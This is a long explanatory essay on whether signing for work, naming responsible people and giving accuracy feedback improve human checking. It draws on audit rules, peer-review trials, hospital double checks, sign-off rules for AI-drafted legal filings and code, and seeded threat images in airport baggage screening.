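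Those results fit more careful auditing. The higher fees may have paid for more hours of work, although partners may also have charged more for putting their names at risk. The extra qualifications are harder to interpret, because some may have exposed real problems and others may have been defensive objections that a nervous reviewer raises against sound work. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of the financial crisis, which peaked a few months after the rule took effect. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes some of the crisis's influence, but the crisis didn't affect every country equally.

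In the United States, audit firms have had to name the lead partner of each public company audit on Form AP since 31 January 2017. They file the form with their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The partner still signs the report with only the firm's name.

Form AP was a compromise. The regulator had first considered a personal signature, partly because it believed signing has psychological effects of its own. Accounting firms objected that partners already felt accountable and that a signature would expose them to lawsuits. One large firm warned that worried partners might be less willing to exercise professional judgement, which would raise costs without improving audits.

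Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported that audit quality and fees rose in the first year of the American rule, and that auditors finished sooner. But quality may have been rising anyway, so Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, looked at whether it rose more among companies whose auditors had to start naming partners than among two other groups. These were companies that had already revealed the partner's name at their annual shareholder meetings and companies whose auditors had signed their reports just before the rule began.

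Cunningham and colleagues found that several measures of quality improved, but for eight of the nine aspects they examined, the improvement was not reliably greater under the new rule. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the rule with the whole improvement, even if quality had risen just as much where investors already knew the partners' names. Fees under the rule rose about 4% more than at companies that had already named the partner, but not reliably more than in the other comparison group.

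Their results are consistent with a modest benefit, because for the eight aspects without a clear effect, they could rule out only effects larger than a third of a standard deviation. An improvement of that size would put about 63 in 100 named partners above the average unnamed one. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so both sets of researchers relied on signs such as unusual accounting adjustments rather than a count of the errors that auditors missed.

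American partners already faced more lawsuits and closer regulation than British partners, so any rule may have had less to improve. The difference between the British and American results may therefore not mean that signing works and appearing on a list doesn't. The Netherlands also introduced a personal signature, and audit quality there showed no substantial change when compared with earlier years and with British companies.

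A name on a regulator's website may also do little if nobody uses it, because a partner who expects nobody to look up her past audits is hardly being evaluated. Supporters of the American rule had hoped that investors would judge partners by their records. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

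### Telling authors who reviewed them

Medical journals have tested signed reviews in randomised trials. Editors normally know who wrote each review, but authors learn the reviewer's name only if she signs. The trials therefore tested what happens when authors, as well as editors, can judge a reviewer by name.

In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen and colleagues sent each of 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ* to two reviewers and randomly chose which one the authors could identify. In *Open peer review* (2000), Walsh and colleagues ran a similar trial with 408 manuscripts at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. By 2010, *BMJ* reviewers routinely signed their reviews, so in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some of them that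 their signed reviews might also appear on the web.

| Trial | Quality of reviews | Time spent | Unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1999: named to authors | 3.09 out of 5, against 3.06 for anonymous reviewers | No reliable difference | 35% declined to review, against 23% |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000: named to authors | Higher when signed | Longer when signed | 24% would not agree to sign |
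| *BMJ*, 2010: signed review might go online | No reliable difference | About 25 minutes longer | 55% declined to take part in the trial |

Reviewers took longer in two of the three trials but wrote better reviews in only one. The reviewers in the 2010 trial may have spent the extra 25 minutes improving their wording, which an author or a member of the public would notice, rather than looking harder for mistakes. Refusals are a drawback that the laboratory experiments on loafing could not reveal, since a student who has turned up for an experiment rarely walks out. At work, those who decline to sign may be careless, or they may be careful people who know how much they could miss.

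In the psychiatry trial, reviewers who signed were also more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. This is the opposite of the defensive strictness that some accountants expected. The reviewers who signed may have been kinder because they had to answer to authors, who hope to see their papers accepted.

Editors in these trials scored the reviews for qualities such as thoroughness and constructiveness. An earlier trial, *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998), counted the errors reviewers caught. The researchers inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers mentioned about two of the eight on average, and those who had to sign found no more than those who did not. This is the most direct evidence on whether a signature helps people catch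 errors. The trial used a single paper and only about half of the reviewers replied, but they missed most of the weaknesses, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it, and both then sign for the dose. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, summarises a study in which Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. The nurses did the mandatory double checks more than 90% of the time, but the two checked independently, without the first telling the second what to expect, in only about 1% of cases.

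A nurse who asks "Can you check this is morphine, 5 mg?" has already told her colleague the answer. The colleague will tend to see what she expects and may also feel dispensable, yet both can honestly sign that they checked.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between mandatory double checks and medication errors. Since nurses double-checked nearly every dose that required it, few unchecked doses remained for comparison, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. When nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, there were slightly but significantly fewer errors. They may have been more attentive because they saw a reason for the check, or nurses who ask for an extra check may be more careful in general.

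The study did not compare signed with unsigned checks, so it can't show what effect the signatures had. It does show that two names on a chart reveal little about how the check was done. The Human Reliability article includes a recollection that nurses on one ward spoke of a "goldfish check", in which someone holds up a bag of clear fluid across the room and a colleague confirms that it is saline, though from that distance the colleague could establish only that it contained no goldfish.

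Nurses also do not always have time for a more careful check. The same writer describes two nurses who had to double-check every intravenous infusion while looking after 12 patients overnight, two of whom needed constant attention. Requiring the nurses to sign for each check would not have given them more help.

The consultancy Human Reliability prefers checks in which people record something they can learn only by looking, such as a pressure reading. At a chemical plant, operators might record the unique number of each drum before emptying it into a reactor, which makes it harder to skip one. But the consultancy warns that such systems take resources to maintain and can introduce new errors.

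### Signing for work that AI has drafted

Courts were among the first institutions to ask people to sign for AI-generated work. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not draft any part of a filing with generative AI, or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The certificate adds a specific reminder for lawyers, whose signatures on filings already identified them and exposed them to sanctions.

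Other judges thought the existing signature was enough. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate in 2023 but decided against it in 2024, reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Relying on that responsibility is risky, since seven lawyers had signed in the Pennsylvania and Kansas cases.

The two Pennsylvania lawyers and the Kansas local counsel might have hesitated to sign a certificate that said "I have opened every case cited here". With only a general signature required, each could think of the check as a colleague's job. But a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it could do the same with a certificate, especially once it becomes a standard paragraph at the end of every filing.

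Thousands of programmers maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. To each change they submit, they add a line beginning "Signed-off-by", which certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding that line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

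The sign-off mainly certifies the code's legal origin, so a programmer could truthfully sign off on a change that will crash the computer. The kernel has a separate "Reviewed-by" line, in which a reviewer states that she has done a technical review and believes the change is sound, but gives no guarantee. Adding the line puts her name on the review and reminds her what a review involves, without making her liable if she is wrong.

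An employer might go further and require a named senior colleague to approve all AI-assisted work. A more experienced reader would then check the work, but the junior person who submits it may feel dispensable.

No court, software project or employer seems to have published a count of errors before and after it introduced a sign-off rule for AI-generated work. The number of sanctioned lawyers is a poor substitute. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 4% contain an invented citation, which makes 40 bad briefs. A new certificate halves the rate to 2%, but lawyers now file 3,000 such briefs, so the courts receive 60 bad ones. The certificate would look like a failure, although there would have been 120 bad briefs without it. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they find more of them.

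The effect of liability is just as hard to assess, because none of the experiments on signing varied the penalty while keeping the signature the same. Nobody knows whether a lawyer who risks a $4,000 fine checks more citations than one who risks only embarrassment.

Someone who has signed nothing may still do the check that matters. Human Reliability says in its article that it used an AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help summarise research. An earlier version cited a nonexistent paper on checking in the nuclear industry, with a journal and page numbers, and the system had supplied a detailed summary of the paper's supposed methods and results. A reader discovered the error when she tried to look the paper up.

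### Being able to defend what one signs

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that institutions should ask whether a person understands, endorses and can defend a judgement, not only whether someone used AI to reach it. Ye calls a judgement that nobody can answer for "unowned". On this view, a reviewer may adopt a criticism that an AI system wrote if she has assessed it independently and could explain it herself. She should not submit an objection that she can't evaluate, even if she wrote it herself.

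Ye's main example comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which barred some reviewers from using AI language models and allowed others limited help. The conference used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions linked to suspect reviews. Ye objects that detecting AI use reveals little about which parts of a review the reviewer delegated, or whether she could have defended them. Detection might catch a reviewer who asked a model to correct her grammar, but would miss one who copied a colleague's opinion without understanding it.

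Ye suggests that institutions identify the judgements that need an owner instead of recording every use of AI. In peer review, these might include whether a paper is new, what its weaknesses are and whether to publish it. For a contract summary, they might be the notice period, the renewal date and the limits on liability. The reviewer would sign for each judgement, agreeing to explain it if challenged and to help correct it if it was wrong.

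This standard would have been demanding but clear for the Kansas briefs. Local counsel could have explained what the briefs argued, but not why the cases he had never looked up supported the argument. If someone had asked him about two of the cases before he signed, he would have had to look them up or admit that he couldn't vouch for them.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* is a position paper and reports no data on whether ownership reduces errors. An articulate reviewer can defend a false claim, and AI systems are good at supplying plausible reasons. A reviewer who knows she will have to defend an AI system's summary of a contract might ask the system to explain it, and become more confident in its mistake. Requiring her to defend the summary would work better if she had to do so by pointing to the contract. A reviewer may also have good reason to doubt a sentence before she can say exactly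 what is wrong with it. If she is allowed to raise only objections she can fully defend, she may let the sentence pass.

Ye also worries about people who carry responsibility without control. The paper draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact in a crash. A reviewer who must approve 200 AI-drafted summaries a day has under two and a half minutes for each, which is enough time to sign them all but not to understand and defend them all. If one turns out to be wrong, her employer will know from the signature whom to blame, even though it never gave her time to do the check.

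## Does telling reviewers their own accuracy improve their checking?

Accuracy feedback always comes with a standard of comparison, which a log or a signature may lack. To tell a reviewer that she caught 15 of 20 errors and objected to 3 sound clauses, someone must know which clauses were wrong.

Feedback could improve her checking by motivating her or by helping her learn. She may try harder because she expects a score, as Cymek's pairs did in the control room before they had received one. She may also learn from her mistakes. If she finds out that she missed four wrong renewal dates, she can pay more attention to renewal dates next month. But she can't work out where to look from a score of 75% alone, so she has to see the clauses she missed.

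An employer could tell the two effects apart by their timing. If reviewers catch more errors in the first week, before any results arrive, they are trying harder. If they later improve only on the kinds of error they were shown, they have probably learned something. The studies below combined measuring people with telling them their results, so they can't separate the two effects.

### How anyone can know the score

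The most obvious way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to have someone reread a sample of her decisions. Suppose she checks 1,250 contract summaries, of which 25 (2%) contain an error. She catches 80% of the bad summaries and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones.

| | Summary has an error | Summary is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects it | 20 | 61 | 81 |
| She approves it | 5 | 1,164 | 1,169 |

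A second reader can find the reviewer's 61 wrongful rejections by rereading 81 summaries, but has to reread 1,169 to find her five misses. A manager who measures only misses therefore leaves out the errors that take much less work to count. The second reader may also overlook the same errors she did.

A manager can instead wait for errors to come to light. This takes no extra work, but errors may surface months later, when the reviewer no longer remembers the document. The record is also one-sided, because a client may complain about a wrong date that the reviewer missed but will never hear about a sound clause that a nervous reviewer struck out.

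Seeded errors allow feedback without the wait, because whoever planted them knows where they are. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who failed to spot rare fake identity cards, points out that if anyone knew the truth about every decision, nobody would need a human checker. Seeding requires someone to know the truth only about the planted errors. To measure wrongful rejections too, the manager can add items she knows are sound.

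### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale for years. In *threat image projection*, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, she inspects the X-ray again with the fake removed; otherwise, staff examine the bag itself. She also learns immediately when she has missed a fake.

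In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these fakes, which 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. To find out whether a screener's score reflected her ability to find real threats, they compared it with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

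Screeners found 79% of the items smuggled in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Seeded errors can therefore measure a real skill. But screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90% on the fakes doesn't mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats.

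The screeners' average score on the fakes rose over the four years. Feedback may have helped, but so may experience, training or better hiring. Screeners may also have come to recognise the fakes, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group working without feedback, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

They also could not measure false alarms. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. If the screeners had only become more suspicious of every bag, their scores on the fakes would also have risen.

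### When errors are rare

Suspicion matters because people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

To explain this, psychologists distinguish *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence she needs before she objects. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, 20 of which contain an error. Under a standard model of such decisions, her results might look like this with exactly the same sensitivity but two different criteria:

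| | Errors caught, out of 20 | Sound items rejected, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects readily | 16 | about 120 |
| Objects reluctantly | 12 | about 40 |

She is no better at spotting errors in the first row than in the second. If her manager reports only the errors she caught, a change in her willingness to object will look like a change in her skill.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets that were either rare or present in about half of the images. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

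When feedback followed every image, the shift was about one standard deviation larger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that the person was right to find nothing, so she learns that there is seldom anything to find. Accurate feedback could therefore lead a reviewer to miss more errors and to reject sound work less often.

The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. The estimate also comes mainly from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways besides feedback. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because researchers published their more striking results. Feedback given only after a block of images showed no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

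The emphasis of the feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which Kunar and colleagues gave people exaggerated feedback about the tumours they had missed. People then objected too readily, the reverse of the usual problem. A manager who sends reviewers a monthly list of their misses but not their wrongful rejections may get the same result.

### More targets or better eyes?

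Planting targets makes them less rare, which should push people back towards objecting. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing people to answer more slowly. Showing people a burst of images with frequent targets, and giving them feedback during it, did help.

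*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback. A target appeared in 2% of them. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target and people learned whether they were right. After these blocks, people missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

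Later studies using the same method had more encouraging results. Professional baggage screeners, and laboratory staff who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, became more willing to flag images and also better at telling targets from harmless images. The method may therefore work better for some tasks than for others.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe had students and other young adults search noisy images for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of them. In one condition, two people searched every image. In the other, only one person searched each image, and the time saved was used to search extra images that always contained a T. These extra images raised the share of images with a T to 44%, and people got feedback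 only on the extra images.

With the planted targets, people spent an average of 22.8 seconds on an image before declaring it clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading, which suggests they were making more effort. They probably found more of the real targets, but they raised more false alarms, and the evidence that their sensitivity improved was weak. In a second experiment, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, people again had more hits and more false alarms, with about the same sensitivity.

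Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. Each of their experiments had only seven pairs of first readers, so they could have missed a modest gain. They also changed the number of readers, the number of targets and the feedback at once, so they could not isolate the effect of feedback. Still, people took nearly 70% longer to declare an image clear, without firm evidence that they got better at distinguishing the targets.

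### Feedback to doctors

Researchers have tested feedback far more often in medicine. In *audit and feedback*, someone compares a health professional's work with a standard and gives her the result. A doctor might learn, for example, that she prescribed the recommended drug to 60% of eligible patients. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has collected randomised trials of this method. The latest edition of its review, *Audit and feedback*, appeared in 2026 and covers 292 studies published up to June 2020, most of them of doctors.

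In the 177 studies that allowed a direct comparison, feedback improved health professionals' compliance with recommended practice by a median of 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points. Giving larger studies more weight produced an average improvement of 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2.

Some of that gain may have come from measures other than feedback. More than half of the groups in the trials also received some teaching, and the improvement was larger where feedback came with more forms of support. It was also larger where people had been doing badly at first.

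Feedback worked better when it concerned the individual's work rather than the team's, as we would expect from the loafing experiments. Comparing people with top performers or a benchmark also helped, but comparing them with the average of all their colleagues made no clear difference. A doctor who learns that she is average may see no reason to change. Feedback was also more effective when a respected colleague discussed it with the recipient and when it came with a specific plan for improvement. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between trials, so they are less certain than the overall result.

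The plans suggest that people need help to turn a score into better work. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes the audit as a way to find where improvement is needed and the feedback as encouragement to change. A reviewer who keeps missing invented citations may need both feedback on those misses and access to a legal database.

Prescribing the recommended drug also differs from finding an error because the doctor usually knows how to prescribe it once she decides to, much as a clerk knows how to refuse a request for someone else's transcript. Nearly half of the studies concerned prescribing and about a third ordering tests. If feedback counts only the tests a doctor failed to order, she could improve her score by ordering needless ones, so the problem of false alarms arises in medicine too.

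### Feedback when an AI gives the advice

The airport screeners worked without AI advice, since their machines did not detect explosives automatically. When people check an AI system that is mostly right, telling them only their overall accuracy can mislead them. Suppose the system writes 1,000 statements and 950 are correct. One reviewer approves everything. Another rejects 25 of the 50 wrong statements, but also 25 of the correct ones. Both reviewers are 95% accurate, although the first caught none of the errors.

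| | Wrong statements rejected, out of 50 | Correct statements rejected, out of 950 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Checks and sometimes errs | 25 | 25 | 95% |

If their manager tells both reviewers that they are 95% accurate, the first will conclude that she doesn't need to check, and the second will conclude that her checking achieves nothing. Useful feedback would report separately how often each reviewer accepted the AI's mistakes and how often she rejected its correct work.

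The results on rare targets suggest another danger, which is that accurate feedback might increase automation bias. The better the AI system, the more often immediate feedback will confirm that a reviewer was right to accept its output, so she might learn to trust it more and check it less. This is an inference from people searching images, and reading a contract may be different. Researchers could test it by giving some reviewers of AI output a result after every item and others a monthly list of their misses and wrongful rejections, then comparing both groups with reviewers who get no feedback.

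Feedback might also help people learn from the AI's mistakes. Workers in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment did not benefit from seeing early errors that nobody pointed out.

### How many errors it takes to judge one person

A reviewer's score depends partly on luck. If her true detection rate is *p* and she faces *n* seeded errors, about 95% of her scores will fall within this margin of *p*:

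1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run and is tested on 25 seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25), or about 16 percentage points. She could score anywhere from 64% to 96% while reading just as carefully. With 100 seeded errors the margin is about 8 points, since halving it takes four times as many errors.

Now suppose her colleague has a true detection rate of 70%, and their manager retrains anyone who scores below 70%.

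| Seeded errors per reviewer | Margin for the 80% reviewer | Chance that the 70% reviewer scores at least as well | Chance that the 80% reviewer is sent for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points | about 25% | 11% |
| 100 | 8 points | about 6% | under 1% |

Rankings are even more misleading. If ten reviewers all have a true detection rate of 80% and face 25 errors each, the luckiest will typically find about 23 and the unluckiest about 17. A manager who gave the luckiest a bonus and the unluckiest a warning would be responding only to chance.

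The task takes even longer with natural errors. If 2% of items contain an error, a reviewer has to check about 1,250 items to encounter 25 errors, and someone else has to identify those errors. At 30 contract summaries a week, that would take her most of a year. Seeding speeds this up only if there are many seeds. At the airport's rate of about 3%, she would see roughly one seeded error a week and need six months to reach 25.

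Airport screeners see far more fakes, an average of 345 every six months in Buser and colleagues' data, but even that was not always enough for a reliable score. The researchers calculated the scores' *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people. Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual.

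In the first six months, a screener had to see 93 fakes for her score to reach a reliability of 0.7, and 159 for 0.8. In the last six months she had to see 189 and 324, and more than four in five screeners had not seen enough for 0.8. By then most screeners were finding so many of the fakes that their scores had bunched near the top, and harder fakes would have spread the scores out again.

EU rules require extra training for screeners when these scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. If a low score is due to bad luck, the extra training wastes a few hours, but a reviewer who loses a bonus has a legitimate grievance.

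An office with too few seeded errors to score each reviewer can still score the team. If ten reviewers face 25 errors each, the combined 250 are enough to measure the team's detection rate to within about five percentage points. Each reviewer can also learn from a single miss without anyone treating it as a measure of her ability. A team score loses some of the motivation that an individual score provides. But it may preserve part of it, because Harkins and Szymanski found that people stopped loafing when they could judge their group's performance.

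The same arithmetic applies to wrongful rejections. A manager should collect enough data on both error detection and wrongful rejections before acting on either, because a reviewer who finds 24 of 25 seeded errors may be excellent or may be objecting to half of everything she reads.

### Are the fakes too easy to spot?

People may learn to recognise the fakes instead of the errors. In threat image projection, a false bomb sometimes appears to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. To test how much these flaws helped screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professionals search images from a large European airport (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*).

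Fakes shown at odd angles were easier to find, but fakes that seemed to pass through other objects were not. About one image in six had an odd angle. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the share of fakes that screeners missed would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Flaws were also much less common in bags than among loose items in a tray, so an airport could avoid many of them by projecting the fakes into bags.

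When a manager plants errors in a document that an AI system wrote, a date she changes by hand leaves no visible trace, but a clause she invents could stand out because it is in her own style. The kinds of error she plants matter more. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting spelling mistakes may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

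It would also inflate her score. The workers in the emissions experiment were much better at catching wrong digits than errors that required them to understand the rules, so they would have looked like good reviewers on a test made up of wrong digits.

### Trust, time and fading effort

Reviewers may resent being tested with planted errors. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because they believed that nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a real clinic. The airport's screeners also knew that the system was monitoring them. An employer can likewise announce that some documents will contain planted errors, without saying which ones. The employer should also reveal each error as soon as the reviewer has made a decision, so that nobody wastes time asking a client about a fake clause.

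Revealing the fakes could also lead people to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fake. Similarly, a reviewer who flags a payment date and learns that nobody planted an error there might withdraw a correct objection. The employer has to make clear that a passage with no planted error can still be wrong.

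Seeding also takes time. At 3% of items it adds little reading, but someone has to write the errors and make sure that none reaches a customer. Chen and Howe's method needed about seven planted images for every ten real ones. They could make room for these only by giving up the second reader, and people also took longer over each image they cleared.

The gains may not last once the testing stops. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a short run of images with frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of people judging pictures of skin lesions, found that the effects of prevalence and feedback persisted from one block to the next, but this was within a single session. An annual test would probably have little effect on how a reviewer reads in the months between tests.

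Testing more often may not solve this. Cochrane's reviewers expected repeated feedback to work better than a single report, but the trials that repeated it tended to find smaller improvements. Hospitals may have chosen repeated feedback for problems that were harder to fix, or staff may have stopped reading reports that repeated the same information. Planting a few errors at unpredictable times during the year would at least give reviewers a reason to expect one in any document, and using a new kind of error each time would give them something to learn.
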